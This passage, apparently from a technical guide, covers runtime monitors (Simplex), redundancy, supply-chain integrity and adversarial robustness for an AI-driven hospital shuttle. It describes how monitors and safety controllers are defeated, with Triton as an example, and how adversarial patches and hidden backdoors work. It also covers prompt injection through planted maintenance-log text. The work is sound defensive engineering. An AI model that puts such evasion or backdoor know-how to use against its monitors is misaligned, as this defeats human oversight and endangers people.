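The main design for this purpose is the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, trace it to engineers who wanted to test complicated new controllers on safety-critical machines without having to trust them. On the shuttle it would work as follows:

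1. The detector and the planner drive the shuttle. Engineers treat their decisions as untrusted.
2. A runtime monitor, a much simpler independent function, checks a few measurements many times a second, such as the distance to the nearest solid object ahead.
3. If a measurement passes a set limit, a switch takes the brakes and motor away from the planner.
4. A fallback controller, simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, brings the shuttle to a safe state, such as a controlled stop.
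5. The planner gets control back only when a stated condition holds, for example when the path has been clear for five seconds.

The shuttle's emergency-braking channel already does steps 2 to 4 for solid objects, and it can do this without being able to drive the route. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, meaning that the AI component proposes actions, which take effect only while the monitor permits them.

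*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* points out that the design works best when checking is easier than doing. Identifying everything on a busy path is hard, but detecting whether something solid is within 5 m is fairly easy. Protective systems for nuclear reactors likewise rely on a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, instead of a detailed picture of the core.

The monitor must also act while the fallback can still succeed. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) warns engineers not to confuse safe states with recoverable ones. Suppose full-force braking slows the shuttle by 6 m/s each second and starts 0.2 seconds after the lidar's measurement. From 20 km/h, the shuttle travels 1.1 m before the brakes act and 2.6 m while braking, a total of 3.7 m. If the monitor waits until a pedestrian is 3 m away, nobody has been hurt yet, but the shuttle will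 hit the pedestrian at about 10 km/h. A limit of 5 m would leave a margin of 1.3 m.

Nesti and colleagues tested the pattern on a small rover that a neural network drove along a 20 m corridor. Their monitor used lidar distances to define three zones. It limited the rover to 1.5 m/s in the first zone and 1 m/s in the second. In the third, it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor reduced these near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the course. The attack was mild because the doubled commands could be at most 2 m/s, and the team had already checked the zones for a frontal approach at about 3 m/s.

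The detector's own confidence score is not a reliable monitor. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for engineering work, notes that such estimates become less reliable when inputs differ from the training data, which is when an independent check matters most. An attacker can also craft an input that makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence.

Several successors adapt Simplex to newer systems. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes Neural Simplex, which pairs a neural network with a verified controller, and Distributed Simplex, which gives each machine in a group its own protection. *ADMITBench* (2026) mentions Black-Box Simplex, for controllers whose inner workings are unavailable, perhaps because a supplier keeps them secret.

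A monitor prevents only the harm it checks for, and the emergency-braking channel doesn't check for stop signs. The manufacturer could add a second check based on the hospital's map of its signs. If the shuttle approached a mapped stop line too fast, the monitor would brake, whatever the detector reported. This check needs a source for the shuttle's position that doesn't rely on the lidar, because a laser attack can shift a lidar-based position by several metres. A magnetic marker under the road before each stop line would be enough.

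### What the monitor must not share with the AI component

A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats several supposedly independent protections. Anything the monitor shares with the detector could become such a cause.

| Shared item | How one attack could defeat both | A remedy for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A laser drowns out the lidar, so neither the detector nor the emergency-braking channel gets usable distances. | Add ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance with sound, and connect them only to the monitor. |
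| Network | An intruder on the planner's computer sends the monitor false readings or switches it off. | Wire the monitor directly to its sensors and the brakes. Let it send reports but accept no messages. |
| Update keys | An intruder who can sign a false detector can also sign a false monitor. | Use separate signing keys, held by different people, and install monitor updates by hand. |
| Supplier | A dishonest employee or a flaw in the supplier's software affects both. | Get the monitor from another company, and check that it doesn't use the same software libraries. |

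The rover shows how hard full separation is. Nesti and colleagues put the monitor in an isolated part of the computer without internet access, which should protect it from someone who breaks into the connected part. But both parts ran on one chip, used the same version of Linux and took their distances from the same lidar. A laser aimed at that lidar could therefore mislead both the neural network and the monitor. The team made these choices because the rover had room for only a small, low-power board and because lidar measures distance better than a camera does.

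Separation has drawbacks for the shuttle too, beyond the risk of adding another supplier. If a technician needs 30 minutes to update each monitor by hand, updating 40 shuttles takes 20 hours, and some will run with a known flaw in the meantime. That is acceptable for a small program that rarely changes, but it would be a poor way to update the detector.

### Redundancy when someone is trying to defeat it

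Two channels that each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 approaches miss together once in a million, provided their errors are independent. Now suppose someone makes an object that hides a pedestrian from both channels in half of approaches. Researchers have already deceived a camera and a lidar with one specially shaped object, so this is a reasonable case to plan for. While the object is present, the joint miss rate is one half, which is 500,000 times the calculated rate. If the object is present in a share *r* of all approaches, the overall rate is

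0.5*r* + 0.000001(1 − *r*).

The attack contributes as much as all the accidental misses when *r* is about one in 500,000. For a shuttle that approaches 200 pedestrians a day, that is one approach in nearly seven years.

Adding a third channel of the same kind may not help. If the object deceives all three together in half of approaches, the joint miss rate is still one half. If the third channel is instead a crude ultrasonic sensor that misses one pedestrian in 50 and is unaffected by the object, the joint miss rate when the object is present falls to 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. Here, a mediocre sensor that works on a different principle helps more than an excellent one that the same object can deceive. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* reaches a compatible conclusion about systems in general, that diverse channels improve reliability but engineers find it very difficult to say by how much.

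Engineers must also decide how to combine the channels. The table applies if each channel misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 approaches and accidental misses are independent.

| Rule for braking | Accidental miss rate | Channels to deceive to hide a pedestrian | Channels to deceive to force a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels can brake | 1 in a million | Both | One |
| Both of two channels must agree | About 1 in 500 | One | Both |
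| Two of three channels must agree | About 3 in a million | Two | Two |

With two channels, the manufacturer can make it hard to hide a pedestrian or hard to force a stop, but not both. Al-Eryani proves a general version of this limit, using a simplified model of a mobile-phone network with noise-free measurements. If an attacker can falsify *q* channels, a monitor that must never intervene needlessly can guarantee safety only if the remaining channels still reveal the system's state after removing any 2*q* channels. If all the sensors measure the same distance, this requires at least 2*q* + 1 sensors, so three can tolerate one false reading. If there are only two sensors, and one reports 4 m and the other 30 m, no computation can show which is false.

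The monitor does not have to decide which reading is true if it brakes whenever any reading that might be true is dangerous. Al-Eryani simulated the same attack on a monitor that worked this way and on one that relied on an estimate of the system's state. When the monitor acted on an estimate that the attacker had chosen, it never intervened, and the system reached more than 50 times its safety limit. When it acted on the worst state consistent with the measurements, the system stayed below 60% of the limit. If the shuttle's monitor acts on the worst case, one falsified sensor can force a stop.

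The result changes if the attacker can't reach some of the channels. In Al-Eryani's model, three trusted counters inside the network were enough to work out its state, even if the other six channels were all false. The shuttle's wheel-speed sensors can be trusted in much the same way, but any sensor that detects pedestrians has to be open to the outside world. Signing the lidar's data wouldn't solve this, because a valid signature only shows that the data came from the lidar, which may have measured light from an attacker's laser.

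### Triton, an attack on the protection itself

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers, which are separate from the ones that run the plant, shut it down if the process becomes dangerous, much as the shuttle's emergency-braking channel stops the shuttle. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the intruders moved from the company's ordinary computer network to the one that controlled the plant, and from there to the safety system, where they installed malware known as Triton.

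The malware altered the controllers' built-in software in memory so that the attackers could change what the controllers did. Each controller has a key switch that blocks reprogramming unless someone turns it to the programming position. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis, reports that the installed malware accepted commands whatever the position of the switch. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises a US indictment alleging that the attackers wanted the plant to run unsafely while appearing normal.

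The attack failed because the malware had bugs. Several controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant shut down automatically. The Department of Justice counts two such emergency shutdowns. Investigators then found the malware. The FBI says the attackers later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

ICS-CERT points out that disabling a safety system does no damage by itself, because a plant that is running correctly keeps doing so. To hurt someone, the attacker would also have to upset the process. With an AI component, this may be unnecessary. If a shuttle approaches 200 pedestrians a day, a detector that misses one in 1,000 will miss one about every five days, so someone who secretly disabled the emergency-braking channel would only have to wait for an ordinary error.

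The FBI's advice for plants also suits the shuttle's monitor. It includes keeping safety controllers on an isolated network, sending their data out through a one-way gateway, locking their cabinets, and showing operators an alarm whenever a controller's switch is in the programming position. ICS-CERT lists several similar measures among its own and warns that none of the measures on its list is a complete solution, so the shuttle's staff could also test the monitor every morning by placing a target in the shuttle's path and checking that the shuttle brakes. If someone disabled the monitor just after a test, the chance of an unprotected miss before the next test would be about one in five. Without the tests, an unprotected miss would eventually be almost certain.

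IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) gives makers of industrial machines separate guidance on attacks against safety controls. It excludes physical bypassing, so it doesn't cover an operator who tapes down the cover switch on the blade machine.

### When the safe state is what the attacker wants

The Triton attackers failed to disable the plant's protection unnoticed, but they still caused emergency shutdowns. An attacker who wanted only disruption could aim for a shutdown. Al-Eryani shows that an attacker who can push a system to the monitor's limit decides when the fallback takes over. The monitor may prevent an injury, but the result is still a loss of service.

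Researchers have used printed patches to stop simulated vehicles, and protesters have used cones to stop real ones, but there seems to be no documented case of someone stopping a whole fleet with false obstacles. If the shuttles shared obstacle reports and stopped for every one, a single false report might stop all 40. If one remote operator needed three minutes to check and clear each shuttle, the last would wait two hours, possibly in front of the ambulance entrance. Each shuttle should therefore stop only for what its own sensors detect, and slow down when another shuttle reports an obstacle.

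Stopping is also only one of the possible responses.

| Response | When it suits the shuttle | Weakness under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Something solid is a few metres ahead. | It is easy to trigger. Hard braking can throw standing passengers, and the stopped shuttle may block a crossing. |
| Continue in a degraded mode, such as at 5 km/h | One sensor is unreliable, but another still works at short range. | An attacker can keep the service slow for hours. |
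| Hand over to a person | The shuttle has already stopped, and someone has to judge whether it can go on. | One operator can't handle many shuttles at once, and the operator's picture may come from the deceived sensors. |

Degraded operation is useful because stopping distance falls quickly as the shuttle slows. At 5 km/h, with ordinary braking and half a second before the brakes act, the shuttle stops in about 1 m instead of the 8 m it needs at full speed. Short-range ultrasonic sensors are then good enough, and the shuttle can leave the crossing before it stops. Human takeover is too slow to prevent a collision, because a shuttle at full speed covers 44 m in the eight seconds an operator might need to understand the scene.

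The shuttle should therefore brake hard only for a solid object close ahead. In other uncertain situations, it should slow down, continue to a place where it can stop without blocking anyone, and then call the operator. Other machines need different fallbacks. Stopping a ventilator would endanger the patient, so its fallback might be a fixed breathing rate.

The rule for restarting after a stop affects how much an attacker gains by causing one. Gleirscher and colleagues describe an industrial robot arm with two such rules. When the arm stops because it and a worker are in the hand-over area at the same time, it resumes by itself after the worker leaves. When it stops because someone has entered the guarded area around it while it is moving, it resumes only after the person has left and acknowledged a safety notice. With automatic restarting, a briefly projected image delays the shuttle by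 a few seconds. If every restart needed an operator, the same image could keep the shuttle stopped until an operator was free. The manufacturer could require an operator's approval only when stops repeat at one place or when the sensors contradict each other.

### When safety and security measures conflict

Protections can also get in each other's way. Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues (2015), in *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems*, distinguish four relations between safety and security, and the shuttle has examples of each:

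- **Conditional dependency:** one depends on the other. The emergency-braking channel is safe only if nobody can change its 5 m limit.
- **Mutual reinforcement:** a measure for one also helps the other. A record of every disagreement between the detector and the monitor helps engineers find both faults and attacks.
- **Antagonism:** a measure for one harms the other. A locked door keeps intruders out of the shuttle but can trap passengers in a fire.
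- **Independence:** the two don't affect each other. Encrypting the list of passengers makes no difference to the brakes.

Only antagonism requires a choice, and often a better design can avoid even that. Suppose the security team wants every computer between the detector and the brakes to authenticate each message, that is, to check who sent it. The two teams could decide the matter in five steps:

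1. The safety team states the limit. The brakes must act within 0.5 seconds of sensing, and the shuttle now needs 0.45, so 50 milliseconds are available.
2. The security team measures the delay. Each check takes 3 milliseconds and a message passes through three computers, so the total is 9 milliseconds, during which the shuttle travels 5 cm. This is acceptable. It would not be on a faster machine, such as the balancing pendulum that Nesti and colleagues controlled in cycles of 4 milliseconds, where a single check would use three-quarters of the cycle.
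3. Both teams consider what happens when a check fails. If the brakes ignore the message, a damaged message could prevent braking. If they obey it, an intruder could stop the shuttle.
4. They look for a design that avoids the choice. The monitor can have its own wire to the brakes, which needs no authentication because nobody can reach it without opening the shuttle. Commands to accelerate or release the brakes go over the network and need authentication. If valid messages stop arriving, the shuttle slows down.
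5. If no such design exists, the person with authority over both teams decides, records the remaining risk and sets a date for reviewing it.

Many systems block an account after several wrong passwords, so an attacker could enter wrong passwords on purpose to lock the operator out while passengers are trapped. The passengers' stop button and door release should therefore work without a login, though the doors should open only once the shuttle has stopped. The operator's commands to move the shuttle should still require a login, and a second control room can take over if the first is locked out.

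If the shuttle encrypts all its internal messages, a technician with a standard diagnostic tool can't find out why it braked, and investigators may not be able to reconstruct an accident. The object list needs protection against changes more than secrecy, so the shuttle can authenticate the messages that carry it without encrypting them. It should still encrypt what it sends wirelessly.

Gleirscher and colleagues describe two more conflicts. Access rules can block data that a safety function needs, and detailed security logging can slow down functions that have to act on time.

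In most of these cases, only the more dangerous action requires permission. The drawback is that anyone on board can press the stop button for fun, but each press stops only one shuttle.

### The December 2025 guidance for industrial plants

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other government agencies, representing seven countries in all, published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical processes such as water treatment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends much the same structure as Simplex. Every process that uses AI should have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set the performance and safety thresholds that trigger the failsafe, and add the new ways the AI can fail to their existing safety procedures.

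The agencies also advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person in the loop. Where AI does influence control, they recommend adding points at which a person can intervene, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They recognise that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand, and they recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other instruments and their own senses. If a plant relies on manual control as its fallback, staff also need to practise it regularly, or they may not be able to use it when needed.

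They prefer to transfer data one way. The plant sends its measurements out to the AI system, which has no permanent connection back in, so an intruder who takes over the AI can't use it to reach the controllers. This suits a program that predicts when a generator will need repair, but not an AI component that has to influence equipment within a second, such as the shuttle's detector. Such a component needs an inward path guarded by a monitor. Even with one-way transfer, false advice can do harm if a person acts on it.

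The guidance is strictest about language models. The agencies advise that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can hallucinate (produce plausible but false information).

Language models have become much more capable since then, which weakens the argument from ordinary mistakes. The argument from deliberate attack is stronger, because a low error rate on ordinary questions is little evidence of how a model responds to prompt injection, such as text planted in a maintenance log. The agencies list prompt injection as a separate risk, and they also warn that AI systems may respond too slowly for control and that their decisions are hard to audit. Many safety decisions are also simple. Closing a valve when the pressure passes a limit takes a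 line or two of code, and a language model would only add new ways to fail.

Recent designs still follow the advice in substance. *ADMITBench*, published in August 2026, tests language models that advise industrial operators. It treats each recommendation as an untrusted proposal, which an independent evaluator accepts or rejects. *GURU*, from November 2026, places a rules engine between its learned agents and verified conventional programs. It also reports that the US nuclear regulator expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. These sources show what designers and regulators currently prefer, which is weaker evidence than a trial of an unsupervised model would be.

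The advice therefore still holds for the final decision on whether a protective function acts, but a ban on any contribution to safety would be too broad. A language model could help engineers list hazards, explain an alarm to an operator or request a shutdown, as long as it can't cancel one. Its shutdown requests also need a limit, because an attacker could use the model to halt the plant by inserting the right text into its input. Giving a model the final decision would require evidence that it resists deliberate attack as dependably as the safety function requires, and better scores on ordinary questions wouldn't provide that.

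## Protecting the model and its supply chain

A monitor can't catch every error, so it is still worth making the shuttle's detector harder to deceive. The safety team should maintain the protections that do this, because most of them also affect how well the detector works in normal operation. The security team supplies the attacks to defend against. It is also mainly responsible for making sure that the detector on the shuttle is the one its developers meant to install.

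### Training on attacks

Adversarial training prepares a model for evasion attacks by attacking it throughout its training. Developers choose the weights *w* to minimise the formula that described the security problem earlier:

average of [ maximum over *d* in *D* of *L(f(x + d; w), t)* ]

*L* again measures how far the model's output for the altered picture *x + d* is from the correct answer *t*, and *D* is the set of changes an attacker could make. Training repeats three steps:

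1. For each picture in a small batch, a program searches for the change *d* that causes the largest error. It usually takes several small steps, each in the direction that increases the error fastest, and trims the change whenever it leaves *D*.
2. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered pictures.
3. The program starts a new search for the next batch, because the weights have changed.

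Each search step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with a ten-step search takes about 11 times as much computing. If the shuttle's detector normally trains in two days, the hardened version takes about three weeks, and so does every later update.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests hardened models with a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed its 186 entries in July 2026. The best model on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, was right on 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.28% of attacked ones. The attacks could change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by up to 8. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, the best model was right on 78.8% of unaltered pictures and 62.12% of attacked ones, with changes of up to 4. Both models date from 2024, as does the newest entry on the leaderboard.

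Hardening also makes models worse at ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, the hardened models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture. For the shuttle, this could cost more than the attacks do. Suppose hardening raises the share of pedestrians the detector misses on ordinary days from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, but lowers the share it misses under attack from 90% to 40%. If an attack is present in a share *r* of approaches, hardening prevents more misses than it causes only when

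0.5*r* > 0.002(1 − *r*),

which means that *r* has to exceed about 1 in 250. A shuttle that approaches 200 pedestrians a day would have to meet an attack almost daily. These miss rates are invented, but the manufacturer can measure the real ones and repeat the calculation. It can also look for a cheaper method. The CIFAR-10 entry with the smallest loss in Bunzel's comparison combines a hardened model with an ordinary one, and was 4.27 points less accurate than the best ordinary model.

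The leaderboard scores also measure resistance to faint changes across the whole picture, whereas a sticker changes a small area a lot. Developers can include stickers in *D*, but *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that a model trained on one type of attack can become too specialised in resisting it. Developers also can't be sure that the search found the worst change, and if it didn't, a stronger search may later find one that defeats the model.

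### Proving that small changes have no effect

Certified methods avoid this uncertainty by proving that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved such a result for a method that works with any classifier. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. No change to the original picture smaller than *R* can alter that answer, where

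*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

- *R* is the certified radius. To compare a change with it, square the change in each colour value, add up the squares and take the square root.
- *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, which measures how strong it is.
- *p*A is the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer for a noisy copy. A lower estimate is safe to use.
- *p*B is the probability of the second most common answer. A higher estimate is safe to use.
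- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, because 99% of the curve lies below 2.326, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326.

If *σ* is 0.5, *p*A is 0.99 and *p*B is 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The proof works because an attacker who changes the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the classifier must give many of the same answers. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes for a given shift. With the numbers above, a shift of 0.5 could reduce the winning answer's share from 99% to 91% at worst. The share could not fall to 50%, where the answer would lose the vote, until the shift reached 1.16.

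That limit is too small for stickers. If colour values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, a change of √3, or about 1.73. A white sticker covering 20 by 20 black pixels is a change of about 35, or 30 times the radius of 1.16. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over all 150,528 values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels alters each value by 0.003. The guarantee is therefore relevant to attackers who make faint changes to the data between the camera and the model, but not to those who use printed stickers.

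Nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a large model, so engineers estimate it from samples. To be 99.9% confident that it is at least 0.99, they would need 688 noisy copies that all produce the same answer. At ten frames a second, that is almost 7,000 classifications every second. More noise increases the radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, but for only 12% at 3.0. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a later improvement in which a generative model removes the noise before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that this method still works less well at larger radii because the generative model misjudges the noise.

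### Covering up the sticker

Other certified methods are built for stickers and other patches, which can change a limited area as much as the attacker likes. PatchCleanser, a well-known example, covers parts of the picture with blank masks:

1. Engineers choose the largest patch to defend against and arrange a set of masks so that at least one would completely cover such a patch, wherever it is.
2. The model classifies the picture under each mask in turn. If all the answers agree, the defence accepts that answer.
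3. If they disagree, the defence takes each picture with a minority answer and adds a second mask in every position. It accepts an answer that stays the same under all the second masks.

A wrong answer that depends on the patch can't pass the third step, because one of the second masks covers the patch. The right answer passes if the model can recognise the object with any two masks in place, which engineers can check beforehand on clean pictures. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) points out that such guarantees cover every attack within the stated limits, including those nobody has invented yet.

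*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that PatchCleanser's guarantee covers 62.1% of ImageNet pictures for a patch that takes up 2% of the picture. PatchCleanser hardly affects ordinary accuracy, which is 83.9% with the defence and 84.8% without it. Lyu and colleagues report that the guarantee of their own, faster method covers 75.5% of pictures, but that figure needs caution because their theorems prove only that the masks cover every possible patch, not that an attacker can't win the vote through the masked copies in which the patch is still visible.

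The guarantees weaken quickly as patches grow or multiply. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCURE, a more efficient relative of PatchCleanser, on images 224 pixels wide. PatchCURE certified 63.5% of them against one patch 16 pixels wide, 53.4% against one patch 32 pixels wide, and none against two patches of 48 pixels or more.

Certifying test pictures is also different from certifying what a camera has just recorded, which may already contain a patch. PatchCURE can recover the right answer from a patched picture, but it can't certify that it has done so. Zhou and colleagues developed a method that can, and it certified 35.1% of pictures that a 16-pixel patch had caused the unprotected model to misclassify. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each, during which the shuttle would travel almost 14 m.

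A reliable warning may be more practical for the shuttle than a corrected answer, because the shuttle can slow down when warned. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes defences that guarantee a warning for any harmful patch on a certified picture.

All these results are for classifiers. ObjectSeeker applies masks to object detectors to stop patches from hiding objects. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that its certified robustness was 10 to 40 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods, with a loss of about 1% in performance on clean images. ObjectSeeker is the closest match to the case of the sticker on the stop sign, but masking fails if the sticker covers most of the sign, because a mask over the sticker also hides the sign.

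### Proofs about small networks

Engineers can sometimes prove a property for a whole range of inputs instead of checking them one at a time. A verification program starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and works out the possible range after each layer of the network. For example, if *a* is between 0.4 and 0.5 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2*a* − *b* must be between 0.5 and 0.9. If the final range is too wide to show whether the property holds, the program splits the inputs into smaller ranges and tries again, until it proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

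*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well these programs now perform. One set of problems concerns 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 artificial neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The three best programs answered all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question, and found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. For larger networks that classify small pictures, the best program answered 80% of the questions. The competition also includes a simplified object detector that takes pictures of only 52 by 52 pixels.

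Models withstand attack tests on many more pictures than they can be proven to classify correctly. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 in each colour value, the competition's best certified model was provably right on 35.49% of pictures, and it was right on only 57.19% of unaltered ones. The leaderboard's best model withstood the standard attacks on 75.28%. For many of the pictures in that gap, nobody knows whether a better attack would succeed.

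The verification programs also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. A manufacturer that relies on a proof should get it from two independently written programs.

The shuttle's camera detector is far too large for this method. But if the manufacturer replaced the hand-written speed controller with a small network, the safety team could try to prove that the network always brakes when an obstacle is within 5 m. The proof would apply only to the distance the network receives. If a laser makes the lidar report 30 m instead of 4 m, the verified controller will keep driving even though the proof still holds.

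### Filters and attackers who know about them

A filter changes or rejects suspicious input before it reaches the model. It might blur the picture, compress it or look for areas with unusual patterns. Filters need little computation and no retraining, and they often work well against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

The simple model from earlier, which multiplies 10,000 pixels by weights of +1 or −1 and adds up the results, shows why that isn't enough. Suppose a filter replaces every block of four pixels with its average, and the filtered picture of a stop sign scores +50. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.015. If the weights are randomly arranged, the original attack lowers the score by about 37.5, because many of its changes cancel out within a block. The model still reports a sign, so the filter appears to work. An attacker who knows about the filter adds up the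 four weights in each block and changes all four pixels in the same direction. This lowers the score by about 56, and the model no longer reports a sign.

Many published defences have failed in this way. Cohen and colleagues list several studies in which stronger attackers defeated defences that had looked sound. The same is happening with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks that adapted to 12 well-known defences and fully or largely defeated all of them. The security team should therefore assume that the attacker has a copy of the filter, and design its own test attacks to get past it. A filter that passes tests only against old attacks is still useful against people who copy published patterns, but the safety team shouldn't treat it as a reason to weaken any other protection.

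### Making sure it is the intended model

None of these methods helps if someone has replaced the detector or corrupted its training. Several supply-chain protections rely on a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash.

| Protection | Attack it addresses | What it leaves open | Maintained by |
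|---|---|---|---|
| Record of each picture's source and hash | Someone swaps pictures after the dataset's compilers have checked them | Pictures that were harmful from the start | Security |
| Second check of a sample of labels | A labeller falsifies boxes or labels | Triggers in correctly labelled pictures | Safety |
| Inventory of models, datasets and software | A corrupted component stays in use after its discovery elsewhere | Corruption that nobody has discovered | Security |
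| Signed models and updates | Someone forges an update or alters it on the way | Poisoned data, and changes made before signing | Security |
| Secure boot | Someone alters the software stored on the shuttle | Changes after the computer has started | Security |
| Checks on weights in memory | Someone flips bits while the detector runs | Errors between two checks | Safety |
| Backdoor screening | Someone hides a trigger in the data or weights | Triggers unlike those the screen looks for | Security |

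**Data.** If a dataset's compilers record a hash of each web picture they approve, developers can reject any picture that has since changed. This also rejects some harmless pictures, because websites often resize or compress them. Label checks rely on sampling. If a labeller has deliberately mislabelled 250 of the manufacturer's 200,000 pictures, a second check of 2,000 random pictures has a 92% chance of including at least one. But if honest labellers get 1% of pictures wrong, the sample will also contain about 20 ordinary mistakes. The checkers should therefore look for patterns, such as one person's errors all involving pedestrians with umbrellas.

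**Signatures.** The manufacturer signs each release with a secret key, and the shuttle checks the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved exactly these weights, but not that the training data were clean. The shuttle should also store its current version number and refuse older releases, so that an attacker can't resend one.

The training computer can protect the steps before signing by producing a signed record with the hashes of the dataset, the training program and the finished weights. A separate release computer then rejects any weights that don't match a record. This would catch an intruder who replaces the detector after training, but not one who controls the training computer. With ordinary software, a second team can check for that by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing the results bit by bit. This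 is harder with a model, because training twice on graphics cards often gives slightly different weights.

**Secure boot.** When the shuttle's computer starts, a small program that nobody can change checks the signature of the next program before running it. That program checks the next one, and so on up to the detector. The manufacturer has to include the weights file in this chain, because a system that checks only programs would load altered weights.

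**Memory.** Bit flips happen after these checks, so the shuttle has to keep checking the weights while it drives. Suppose the detector's weights take up 200 megabytes and the computer can hash 2 gigabytes a second. A full check would take 0.1 seconds, as long as a camera frame. The computer could instead check a tenth of the weights during each frame and cover them all every second, but a corrupted weight could then go unnoticed while the shuttle travels 5.6 m.

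It makes sense for the safety team to own this check, because stray radiation can flip bits too. But the simple checksums that engineers use against random faults may not be enough, since an attacker who can choose several flips might find a combination that leaves the checksum unchanged. A cryptographic hash prevents this if the correct hash values are stored in a protected chip. The check should also cover the code that runs the model.

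**Inventories.** CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing the parts of a software product, now have fields for models and datasets. If researchers find a backdoor in a public pretrained model, the manufacturer can use a list in either format to see which of its 40 shuttles run a detector derived from that model. Without the list, engineers would have to reconstruct the detector's history while the shuttles kept running or sat idle.

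### Looking for a backdoor

Engineers can look for backdoors in either the training data or the finished model. Huang, Erfani and colleagues, who found the accidental backdoor in a public dataset, looked for pictures whose internal representation in the model had unusually few close neighbours. Poisoned pictures stood out this way, and the method could screen about 3 million pictures in 15 minutes on four graphics cards. The method requires the training data, which a manufacturer that downloads a pretrained model may not have.

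Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, needs only the model and some clean pictures. For each possible answer, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that answer for every picture. If one answer needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that pattern is probably a trigger. The method detected all six backdoored models in its developers' original tests, but those models had small, fixed triggers, which suit the search. A trigger such as a mug photographed from several angles is harder to find. So is a backdoor that makes a detector overlook objects, because it produces no false answer to search for.

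In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who controls training can plant a backdoor that no practical test of the model's inputs and outputs will find. For some simple types of network, even examining the weights won't reveal it. Passing such tests is therefore no reason to relax control over who trains the model.

A positive result also needs checking. Suppose a screen catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Only about one in 56 flagged models would actually have a backdoor. If the screening method reconstructs the trigger, the security team can check the alarm by adding that pattern to ordinary test pictures of stop signs and seeing whether the detector stops reporting the signs.

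## Testing the protection and making the safety case

The shuttle now has a hardened detector, a separate monitor and signed updates. Before the shuttle carries passengers, the manufacturer must test whether these protections still work when someone attacks them. It must also show the hospital, and often a regulator, why the results are good enough.

### From altered pictures to the test track

Cheap tests can cover thousands of attacks, but realistic ones can cover only a few dozen. The manufacturer should therefore start with the cheap tests and pass the most damaging attacks on to the next stage.

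| Stage | Set-up for the shuttle | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component attacks | The detector alone processes altered pictures and lidar scans. | How often each attack causes an error, and at what distances | Whether the error changes how the shuttle moves |
| Full-system simulation | All the shuttle's software drives through a simulated campus. | Whether an error leads to a collision, over thousands of runs | Whether real light, ink and sensors behave like the simulated ones |
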